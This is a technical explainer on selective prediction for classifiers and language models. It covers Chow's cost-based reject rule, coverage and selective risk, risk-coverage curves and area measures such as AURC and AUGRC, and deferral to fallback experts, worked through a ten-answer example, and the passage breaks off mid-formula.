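# Chow's reject rule and risk-coverage curves: when a generative model's output should be withheld

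## What it means for a model to withhold an answer

In selective prediction, a machine learning system releases a model's output only when the output's confidence score is high enough, and withholds it otherwise. The technique, whose older name is the reject option, dates from the 1950s, when engineers wanted machines that read printed characters to set the doubtful ones aside. It is needed because trained models return an output for every input, including those they are unlikely to get right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives medical diagnosis and engineering as areas where a wrong prediction can do serious harm and where a human expert could take the doubtful cases instead.

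*Abstention* means withholding an output; older papers call it "rejection". A *confidence score* is a number meant to be higher for outputs that are more likely to be correct, and it need not be a probability. The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the system releases an output. The score and threshold together form the *gate*.

### The path of one query

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model generates "1869". Separate software then scores the answer, perhaps using the probabilities the model assigned to its words or how often the model repeats the answer when run again. If the threshold is 0.80 and the score is 0.85, the user sees "1869". If the score is 0.55, the system withholds the answer, even though the model has already generated it and it may well be right. The user instead sees a notice that no reliable answer is available, or the system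 sends the question to a person or a stronger model.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) represents a classifier that can withhold its answer as a predictor $f$ paired with a selection function $g$. The selection function compares the value of a confidence function $\kappa$ with a threshold $\theta$.

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x)\ge\theta \quad (g(x)=1)\\ \text{don't know} & \text{otherwise} \quad (g(x)=0)\end{cases}$$

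Their $f$ sorts images into classes. For a generative model, $f(x)$ is a piece of text, and the definition still applies as long as somebody can say which texts count as correct. That is easy for a question about the Suez Canal and much harder for a summary of a legal contract.

A gate can also sit elsewhere in the system. Hendrickx and colleagues call the arrangement above a "dependent rejector", because the decision depends on what the predictor produced. A "separated rejector" comes before the predictor and uses only the input. It saves computation because the model never runs on rejected inputs, but it tends to miss the model's own mistakes because it has no access to the output. In an "integrated rejector", abstention is one of the model's possible outputs, as when a language model learns to write "I don't know". Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment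 in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to solve a query or delegate it before attempting any answer. In one of their mathematics settings, that decision took about 151 tokens (word fragments) per query, and the model did not write a full solution when it delegated.

### Ten answers and one threshold

Most of the arithmetic below uses one small example. A model has answered ten questions, and a person has checked every answer.

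| Answer | Confidence | Checked | With a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | released |
| 2 | 0.92 | right | released |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | released |
| 4 | 0.85 | right | released |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | released |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | withheld |
| 7 | 0.60 | wrong | withheld |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | withheld |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | withheld |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | withheld |

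A threshold of 0.80 releases five of the ten answers, one of them wrong. *Coverage* is the share of all inputs for which the system releases an output, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among released outputs, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. Without a gate, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 40%. The gate halves the error rate, but it also withholds answers 6 and 8, which were right.

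The general definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all inputs:

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Selective risk and coverage mean little separately. As El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, a gate that withholds everything never releases an error, so a selective risk of 1% is uninformative without the coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which shows every trade-off between the two that a given score allows.

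Selective risk counts errors as a share of released answers, but C. K. Chow, the engineer whose papers founded the theory, counted them as a share of all inputs. Readers of the older literature can easily confuse the two. In Chow's accounting, the ten answers give an error rate of 10%, a reject rate of 50% and a correct-recognition rate of 40%, which add up to 100%. Dividing the error rate by the 50% coverage gives the selective risk of 20%, which is the figure that matters to a user who sees only released answers.

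### Getting the numbers right and getting the order right

The ten scores average 0.697, but only 60% of the answers are right, so the score overstates the model's accuracy by almost ten percentage points. It is poorly *calibrated*. A score is calibrated when it matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ten answers are too few to check this at each score, but the score is too high in both halves of the table. The top five scores average 0.884, and 80% of those answers are right; the bottom five average 0.51, and 40% are right. Yang and colleagues describe current language models as similarly prone to overestimate their competence and to attempt queries they cannot solve.

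*Ranking quality*, a different property, is how well a score places correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the numerical values. The table's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of these pairs, so the ranking quality, measured by AUROC, is 19/24, or about 0.79. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect order, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Answer 3 causes four of the five failures because it is wrong but scores higher than four right answers.

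Only the order of the scores matters when deciding which answers to release at a given coverage. If we halve every score in the table and lower the threshold to 0.40, the gate releases the same five answers, even though the scores are now far too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of a very simple score, the largest class probability from the network's last layer. A gate needs only a coherent ranking from these numbers, even if, as critics object, they are not trustworthy probabilities. Order was also enough in a test of digit-reading systems run by NIST, the US standards institute. A single file of confidence values gave the entire curve of errors against rejections, because its order fixed which characters to reject first, whereas a file listing rejected characters gave only one point on the curve.

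A model can also attempt about the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones, as happened in an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on explanations from a stronger model so that it would predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct. Attempting every problem would have been slightly more accurate, with 81.8% of decisions correct. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, reached 87.8%.

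### Where the threshold comes from

The operator has to choose the threshold. Chow's rule, for example, derives it from the penalties for an error and for an abstention. If the score is not a reliable probability, the operator also needs a *holdout set*, which is a set of labelled examples, not used in training, for choosing the threshold. The ten answers in the table could serve as a holdout set, though real ones are far larger. Papers often call it a "calibration set", which is confusing because choosing a threshold does not calibrate the score.

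Geifman and El-Yaniv used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They split about 10,000 labelled images at random into two halves, chose the threshold on one and tested it on the other. With a target of 1% error, the gate released labels for 78.2% of the first half, and 0.79% of those labels were wrong. On the second half it released 78.6%, with 0.92% wrong. The threshold also met the target on the second half because the two halves came from the same source.

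The source often changes in deployment. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the holdout set and use, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If questions like number 3 in the table become three times as common after launch, while the other nine kinds keep their frequency, there are twelve questions instead of ten. The gate releases seven answers, and three are wrong. Coverage has risen from 50% to 58%, which would look like an improvement to an operator who monitors only coverage, but selective risk has risen from 20% to 43%, even though the model, the score and the threshold are unchanged.

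That example is a *covariate shift*, the milder of two kinds of shift. Only the frequency of the inputs changes, while each input's *correctness probability*, the true probability that the model's output for that input is correct, stays the same. (If a model samples its answers and gets a question right in about 14 of every 20 runs, its correctness probability on that question is about 0.7. The score is at best an estimate of this number.) The other kind of shift changes the correctness probability itself. For example, after an election replaces the prime minister, the model still answers "Who is the prime minister?" with the same name and the same score of 0.95, but the name is now wrong.

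Unfamiliar inputs are also an old reason for abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues separate "ambiguity rejection", for inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, from "novelty rejection", for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous, and more training data may not help, whereas a letter from another alphabet is novel. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, list distribution shift among the causes of novelty. Novelty is harder for a confidence gate to handle because the score usually comes from the same model, which was not trained on similar inputs, and there is no general reason for that score to be low.

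### From cheque readers to chatbots

Chow wrote the first paper, in 1957, at the Burroughs Corporation, which needed to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and similar documents. It assigned a loss to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the recogniser with the lowest expected loss. The second, written at IBM in 1970, derived how error and rejection trade off in the best possible system. Both papers assumed that the designer knows the probability distributions of the characters and the noise. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a system can reach when it learns from a finite sample. They gave the field the terms "risk" and "coverage", which it still uses, but their theorems are for the special case in which some available rule labels every input perfectly. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied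 the method to deep neural networks. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. By 2024 there was enough work on language models for a survey, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Statistical work has also continued, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) begins its account of prior work with Chow.

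### Probably wrong, or not allowed

With language models, "abstention" has also come to include refusing to give harmful answers. A chatbot that refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent does so because they are dangerous, not because they are uncertain. The instructions might be accurate, in which case a confidence gate would release them, while a filter for harmful content would let through the wrong date for the Suez Canal. Raising the confidence threshold therefore does not reliably prevent misuse, and tightening the content filter does not make answers more accurate.

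Wen and colleagues put both decisions under one definition. Their framework checks whether the query is answerable, whether the model's confidence in its response is high enough, and whether query and response agree with human values, and the system abstains fully if any of the three checks scores zero. This definition is useful for listing everything a chatbot might decline to do, but it is too broad for measurement, because coverage and selective risk refer to correctness and a safety refusal is not a guess about correctness. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of models that answer from supplied documents, excludes "compliance refusal", which follows from a content policy. It measures only "epistemic refusal", which follows from unreliable information and is the kind a confidence gate performs.

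It takes some care to tell from a transcript which kind of refusal occurred. A gate records a score below the threshold, but when a model abstains in its own words, the only evidence is the text. *AbstentionBench* (2025) therefore uses a second language model to read each response and decide whether it abstains. "I don't know", strong expressions of uncertainty and objections to a flawed question all count. Matching key phrases takes less compute, but "I can't answer that" fits either kind of refusal.

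The two kinds of refusal also partly resemble each other inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched sets of prompts to compare the internal representations behind them in open-weight models. It found a shared commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to the type of refusal. The experiments used single questions under controlled conditions, so it is unclear how far this holds in long conversations. A shared mechanism also would not mean that the two kinds of refusal have the same grounds.

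Questions with no answer fall on the epistemic side, though not neatly. Any definite reply to "What will gold cost on 1 March 2090?" is unsupported, so a gate should withhold it. The gate will do so only if the reply's score is low, and Wen and colleagues warn that answerability is difficult to express in terms of a model's confidence.

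## Chow's rule: when abstaining costs less than answering

The threshold of 0.80 in the ten-answer example was arbitrary. Chow's rule derives a threshold from two costs. Let $C$ be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and $A$ the cost of withholding an answer, and let a right answer cost nothing. If an answer has correctness probability $p$, releasing it costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Withholding it costs $A$, whether the answer was right or wrong. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

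$$(1-p)\,C < A,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1-\frac{A}{C}.$$

With $C=10$ and $A=2$, the threshold is 0.8. An answer with $p=0.9$ costs 1 on average to release and 2 to withhold, whereas one with $p=0.6$ costs 4 on average to release. At exactly 0.8, both options cost 2 and the operator can pick either. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 1,000 and 200 give the same threshold. If an abstention costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the operator has no reason to withhold any answer.

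Right answers can also carry a cost, or a reward, which is a negative cost. In Chow's two papers, which the IEEE volume *Machine Recognition of Patterns* reprints, a correct reading costs $w_c$, a rejection $w_r$ and a misreading $w_m$. The best recogniser then rejects when the probability of error exceeds

$$t=\frac{w_r-w_c}{w_m-w_c}.$$

In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied this version to language models that answer questions about intensive-care patients by querying a hospital database. A right answer earned 1 point, withholding an answer to an answerable question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. Thus $t=1/(1+\lambda)$, and an answer should be given when its probability of being correct is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points, the minimum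 probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A separate classifier estimated the probability from the transcript of each run, and the team calibrated these estimates on 2,160 questions before applying the rule.

On 2,101 further questions, GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, got 46% of its delivered answers wrong. At a penalty of 1, Chow's rule and a filter for unanswerable questions together reduced coverage from 84% to 55%, raised accuracy from 54% to 69%, and raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.24. At penalties of 4 and 9, the system delivered little or nothing and scored about 0.03. A system that refuses every question would score the same, because about 3% of the questions had no answer in the database and refusing those earned a point. Without the rule and the filter, GPT-4o scored −3.02 at a penalty of 9. A smaller language model judged whether results that differed in form were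 equivalent, so the accuracy figures depend partly on its judgement.

Errors can differ in cost too. Chow's 1957 paper remarks that registering a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a 9. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives a separate threshold for each class in the two-class case. Suppose a model classifies two drugs as safe or unsafe to combine, where a false "safe" costs 50, a false "unsafe" costs 5, and an abstention costs 2. The gate should release "safe" only when its probability of being correct is above $1-2/50=0.96$, but it can release "unsafe" above $1-2/5=0.60$. Likewise, if a chatbot answers questions about both drug doses and film release dates, a single threshold will be too lax for the doses or too strict for the films.

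### The rule on ten answers

The table compares several gates on the ten answers, where an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 2. The last column gives each gate's average cost if the scores were the true probabilities of correctness.

| Gate | Released | Wrong | Actual cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.92 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 17.3 |
| Threshold 0.80 (Chow's rule) | 5 | 1 | 20 | 15.8 |
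| Threshold 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 16.8 |
| Release everything | 10 | 4 | 40 | 30.3 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |

Chow's rule has half the cost of answering everything here, but withholding everything has the same cost as the rule, and two other thresholds have lower costs. This can happen because the rule minimises expected cost, while the actual cost depends on which answers turn out to be right.

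The thresholds 0.80 and 0.70 differ only in their treatment of answer 6, which has a score of 0.70. If that score is the true probability that the answer is correct, the average loss is 3 if it is released and 2 if it is withheld. Releasing it still gives the lower loss seven times in ten, because a correct answer adds no loss and a wrong one adds 10. Over many such answers, releasing adds an average of 1 more per answer than withholding, but chance can hide the difference for a while. It takes about 84 answers for the expected total difference to reach twice its standard deviation. An operator who lowered the threshold to 0.70 because it reduced the total loss by 2 on ten answers would be relying on a single answer that happened to be correct.

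The scores are also too high, as the comparison with observed accuracy showed, and Chow's rule is optimal only when the scores are true probabilities. Ten answers are too few to tell whether the inflated scores or luck caused the result.

### What one more abstention buys

In 1970, Chow studied how many errors a system avoids by rejecting more inputs. Suppose the system rejects every input whose error probability exceeds a threshold $t$. With the costs above, $t=A/C$. Let $R(t)$ be the share of inputs it rejects and $E(t)$ the share of all inputs for which it releases a wrong answer.

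Now lower $t$ by a very small amount. The system rejects a few more inputs, all with an error probability of almost exactly $t$. If they make up a share $\Delta R$ of all inputs, the error rate falls by about $t\,\Delta R$. Adding up these small changes, starting from a system that rejects every input with any chance of error, gives

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dE}{dR}=-t.$$

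The minus sign is there because the reject rate falls as $s$ rises.

The slope determines how many more answers an operator must withhold to avoid one more error. At $t=0.2$, withholding another 100 answers removes about 20 errors and about 80 right answers. If an abstention costs 2 and an error costs 10, the extra abstentions cost 200 and the avoided errors save 200, so the rule stops there. At $t=0.05$, it takes 20 abstentions to remove one error. An operator who has set $t$ at 0.05 without thinking about costs is acting as if an error were 20 times as bad as an abstention, and may not agree with that ratio.

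Because the slope flattens as rejection increases, early abstentions remove more errors on average than later ones. Chow noted in 1970 that this matches practical experience, where removing the last few errors takes excessive rejection. The number of errors that early abstentions remove depends on the task. With two classes, the more probable class is right at least half the time, so two abstentions remove at most one error on average. Free-text answers have no such minimum accuracy, so a model's answer to an obscure question can be almost certainly wrong, and withholding it then carries little risk of losing a correct answer.

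Suppose the error probabilities of a model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Then $R(t)=1-2t$ and $E(t)=t^2$. At $t=0.2$, the gate withholds 60% of the answers and releases errors on 4% of all inputs, so its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is $0.04/0.40=10\%$. If an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 2, the average cost per input is 1.6, compared with 2.5 for answering everything and 2 for answering nothing.

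The selective risk here is only half of $t$. Selective risk is the average error probability of all the answers the gate releases, while $t$ is the highest error probability it allows for any one of them. The average can therefore never exceed $t$, and it is usually well below it.

Chow also saw a practical use for the integral. Checking answers is slow and expensive, but counting rejections can be automated, so an engineer could measure the reject rate at each threshold and use it to calculate the error rate without checking any answers. This works only if the probabilities are correct. On the ten answers, with a threshold of 0.80, the calculated error rate is 5.8% of all inputs, but the true rate is 10%. If a model is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low, and the calculation won't reveal the problem. It is safer to follow Chow's other suggestion of comparing the calculated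 curve with one measured on checked answers, and revising the assumptions about the probabilities if the two differ.

### A cost, a risk limit or a coverage floor

Operators often cannot put a number on $A$. Hu notes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, but the costs of rejections generally are not. The two costs may not have a common unit, as when an error harms a patient and an abstention takes ten minutes of a nurse's time. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's formulation with two that do not require a cost of abstention.

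| Formulation | The operator fixes | The gate then seeks | Example on the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | the costs of an error and an abstention | the lowest average cost | costs of 10 and 2: threshold 0.80 |
| Bounded-improvement | a limit on selective risk | the highest coverage | at most 20% wrong: threshold 0.70, coverage 60% |
| Bounded-abstention | a floor under coverage | the lowest selective risk | at least 80% answered: threshold 0.55, selective risk 25% |

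A hospital that will tolerate one wrong answer in a hundred has a risk limit, while a help desk with enough staff for only a fifth of its queries needs the model to answer the rest, which gives it a coverage floor of 80%. Franc and colleagues credit the two constrained formulations to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, but Chow had already found the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate in 1957. That problem is closely related to the coverage floor, because when coverage is fixed, the system with the fewest errors also has the lowest selective risk.

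Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of gate, which compares the *conditional risk* with a threshold. The conditional risk is the expected loss from releasing the model's output for a given input. If every error counts equally, it is 1 minus the probability that the output is correct.

The best gate must release answers in order of conditional risk, lowest first, and the operator's requirement determines only where it stops. Suppose a gate releases the answer to a question with a 30% chance of error and withholds the answer to an equally common question with a 10% chance. Swapping the two would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the gate isn't the best under a coverage floor. It isn't the best under a risk limit either, because the swap would leave room under the limit to release more answers.

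Under a risk limit, the gate adds riskier and riskier answers until the average risk reaches the limit, so the last ones added are riskier than the limit. In the evenly spread case above, a limit of 10% admits answers with up to a 20% chance of being wrong, because safer answers lower the average. "At most 10% of released answers are wrong" therefore does not mean that each answer is at least 90% likely to be right. The same gate is also best for a coverage floor of 40% and for a cost ratio of 0.2.

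The proof holds for any fixed predictor, not just the best possible one. This matters for deployed language models, which no one assumes are optimal. But the proof assumes that the conditional risk is known exactly.

### When several inputs tie

Sometimes many inputs have the same conditional risk, and a plain threshold has to release all of them or none. Suppose 60% of questions have a 5% chance of error, the other 40% have a 20% chance, and the operator will accept a selective risk of up to 10%. Releasing only the easier group gives 60% coverage and a selective risk of 5%, half the limit. Releasing everything gives a selective risk of 11%, which is over the limit. The best gate releases all of the easier group and a random three quarters of the harder one, for 90% coverage and a selective risk of exactly 10%.

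Franc and colleagues therefore include an acceptance probability for inputs exactly at the threshold. A cost-based gate does not need one, because releasing and withholding cost the same at the threshold. A gate whose conditional risk varies continuously does not need one either, because ties have probability zero. But a score that counts how many of ten repeated runs agree has few possible values, so many inputs are likely to tie. Randomising among them can give one user an answer and withhold it from another whose question is equally doubtful. An operator who finds that unacceptable has to give up some coverage.

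### A right probability or a right order

The three formulations lead to the same gate when the conditional risk is known, but they differ in what they require of a score that only estimates it. The cost-based rule compares the score with a threshold calculated in advance, so the score only has to fall on the correct side of that threshold. With costs of 10 and 2, it must be above 0.8 for exactly those answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.8. Other errors don't change the decision. For example, an answer with a true probability of 0.90 is released whether its score is 0.90 or 0.99.

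The constrained formulations need scores that rank inputs correctly and labelled data to set the threshold. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it ranks inputs in the same order as their conditional risk. Squaring the scores in the ten-answer table keeps their order but turns 0.85 into about 0.72 and 0.80 into 0.64. A cost-based gate that still uses a threshold of 0.8 now releases three answers instead of five, and its cost rises from 20 to 24. An operator with a risk limit of 20% would use the checked answers to move the threshold from 0.70 to 0.49 and would release the same six answers as before.

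For this reason, Song and colleagues calibrated their estimates before applying Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. An operator who knows the costs and has enough checked answers can instead try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest average cost. The estimates then only need to rank the answers correctly, but the choice of threshold is subject to the same chance variation that made 0.70 look better than 0.80.

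### When someone else takes the query

So far an abstention has had a fixed cost. In many systems, though, a withheld query goes to a person or a stronger model, which adds a cost and can also be wrong. Suppose this fallback costs 1 per query and is wrong 5% of the time. With an error cost of 10, an abstention costs $1+0.05\times10=1.5$, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of $1-1.5/10=0.85$. If the fallback were wrong 15% of the time, an abstention would cost 2.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.75, so fewer queries should go to the fallback.

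The comparison can happen while the model is still answering. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a reasoning model that stops partway through an answer once its expected future reward falls below the value of the fallback, which saves the computation that the rest of the answer would have taken.

A fallback's reliability usually depends on the question. If it costs $k$ and is right on input $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the system should release the model's own answer when

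$$p(x) > q(x)-\frac{k}{C}.$$

If $q$ is 0.95 everywhere, the threshold is again 0.85. Now suppose the fallback is a lawyer who answers 99% of contract questions and 60% of chemistry questions correctly. The model is right with probability 0.85 on a contract question and 0.60 on a chemistry question. Releasing the contract answer costs 1.5 on average and sending the question to the lawyer costs 1.1, so the lawyer should get it. Releasing the chemistry answer costs 4 and sending that question to the lawyer costs 5, so the model should answer it. No single threshold on the model's confidence can make both choices, because the model is more confident on the question it should hand over.

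Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when consulting an expert has no cost, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. If deferring has the same cost on every input, their framework reduces to the ordinary reject option. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that with several experts, the best rule is to use the answer from whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be correct.

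Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied cascades, in which one model passes some inputs to a second that uses more compute. They proved that the first model's probability of being correct, $p(x)$, is enough to decide which inputs to pass on when it ranks inputs in the same order as $p(x)-q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the second model's probability of being correct. This holds if the second model's error rate is constant. It also holds if both models are less accurate on the same inputs, provided the second model's accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's.

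Jitkrittum and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. In one experiment, the smaller model recognised all the ImageNet classes, while the larger fallback had been trained on every dog image but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, taking the fallback's confidence into account gained little. When it was 4% or 2%, using only a threshold on the smaller model's confidence did noticeably worse, because it sent uncertain images of other things to a fallback trained mainly on dogs. In another experiment, they gave random labels to the training images of some classes. Both models did equally badly on those classes, so the smaller model's low confidence sent the images to a larger model that could not help.

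Checking the fallback's confidence on every input would defeat the purpose of a cascade, which is to avoid running the fallback, which takes more compute, when the first model is enough. The researchers trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, when the fallback would be right and the first model wrong. This improved the trade-off in both experiments. The network was less reliable when the specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other images, because the specialist's strengths were harder to predict and the network could overfit its training data. All these results are for image classifiers. They suggest that a threshold on the first model's own confidence is a reasonable choice when the fallback is a better generalist, but not when it is a specialist.

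A person often has information that the model lacks, such as a patient's appearance or earlier correspondence with a customer, which makes $q(x)$ harder to predict from the input. Mozannar and Sontag also show why training the model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, a simple classifier cannot fit both of two groups of inputs, but an expert could handle one of them perfectly. The classifier does badly on both groups if it is trained alone, because it compromises between them. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to concentrate on one group and leave the other to the expert.

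Whichever method the operator uses, the holdout set now has to include the fallback's answers as well as the model's. If the fallback is human, the operator has to pay people to answer questions that the system would normally answer.

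## Drawing and summarising the risk-coverage curve

We draw the curve by sorting the checked answers by confidence, releasing them one at a time from the most confident to the least, and recording the selective risk after each release. The table shows the results for the ten answers. Its last two columns are for comparison with other curves.

| Released | Newest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Ideal selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten |
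|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
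| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Selective risk rises sharply when the newly added answer is wrong and falls slightly when it is right, so the curve need not rise smoothly. For the ten answers, selective risk is within a 20% limit at coverages of 10%, 20%, 50% and 60%, but exceeds it at 30% and 40%. An operator who raised coverage step by step and stopped at the first breach would settle for 20% coverage and miss the point at 60%.

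The left end of the curve is the least reliable, because each risk there is an average over very few answers. Answer 3 raises the selective risk from 0 to 33%, while answer 10, also wrong, raises it only from 33% to 40%. If answers 1 and 3 swapped scores, the curve would start at 100%. A bigger test set only shifts the problem to lower coverages. With 1,000 answers, a gate at 1% coverage releases ten, and one error among them still adds ten percentage points to the selective risk.

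Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew the curve for 10,000 photographs in 100 classes. Risk fell with coverage, from about 29% at full coverage to 6% at half coverage. Reducing coverage does not always reduce risk. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, plotted the curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate ImageNet classifier. Its risk never fell below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage it rose as the gate became stricter. The score caused this. With a different score computed from the same network's outputs, without retraining, a gate could reach 2% error at 55.3% coverage.

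### The area and the ideal

Comparing dozens of curves by eye is impractical, so most papers reduce each curve to one number. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which is the average of the selective risks in the table. If $r_k$ is the selective risk after releasing the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers,

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k .$$

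For the ten answers, the area under the curve is $2.219/10$, or about 0.222. Lower is better. Ordering the answers at random gives, on average, the model's overall error rate, which is 0.40 here. If a paper plots accuracy instead of risk, it reports 1 minus this area.

AURC depends on how often the model is right as well as on how well the score ranks its answers. As Cattelan and Silva point out, an AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect score on a weak model or from a random score on a model that errs 5% of the time. To separate the two, researchers compare the curve with an ideal one, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give its accuracy at each coverage. In terms of selective risk, for a model with accuracy $a$ and a gate with coverage $c$, it is

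$$R^*(c)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\le a\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{a}{c} & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

With 60% accuracy, the ideal risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage and then climbs to 40% at full coverage. The area under this ideal curve for the ten answers is $(1/7+2/8+3/9+4/10)/10$, or 0.113. For large test sets, the formula $(1-a)+a\ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy, gives nearly the same area as the exact sum. On the 10,000 photographs, the exact area was 0.04802 and the formula gave 0.04800. The formula is too crude for the ten answers, where it gives 0.094.

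*Excess AURC* is the difference between the actual and ideal areas, here $0.222-0.113=0.109$. Cattelan and Silva divide this by the excess AURC of a random score to get a *normalised AURC*, which is 0 for an ideal order and 1 for a random one:

$$\frac{0.222-0.113}{0.400-0.113}=0.38.$$

The ideal order is known only in hindsight, and real scores usually fall short of it, partly because some inputs do not determine the right answer.

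Papers also calculate the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, integrates from a coverage of $1/n$ to 1, and divides by the width of that range. This would give 0.224 for the ten answers, or 0.202 without the division. The same paper warns that averaging AURC over several test folds can give an appreciably different result from computing it once on the pooled predictions. Small differences between papers may therefore come from the calculation rather than the scores under study.

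### Counting errors against all inputs

AUROC, which is 19/24 for the ten answers, measures the ranking alone. Papers often call it "failure AUROC" because it measures how well the score separates the model's failures from its successes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, warned against ranking methods by it. Some methods change the model as well as the score, and a change that makes the model worse can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. If the model had got answer 8 wrong, its accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 50%, but AUROC would have risen from 0.79 to 0.88. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it also takes accuracy into account.

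Three of the four researchers behind that recommendation later helped to write a critique of AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the model's accuracy and the score's ranking quality.
- It should improve if either of these improves while the other stays the same.
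- Its treatment of ranking should have a simple meaning, such as the number of pairs in the wrong order.
- It should work with any confidence score, including one that is not a probability.
- It should work with any measure of error, including partial errors.

They argue that AURC does not reliably improve when accuracy or AUROC does, and that its treatment of ranking has no simple meaning. AUROC ignores accuracy and works only when each output is simply right or wrong. Their alternative starts from *generalised risk*, which counts released errors as a share of all inputs, as Chow did. It is the last column of the table, and it equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under its curve is AUGRC:

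$$\text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 ,$$

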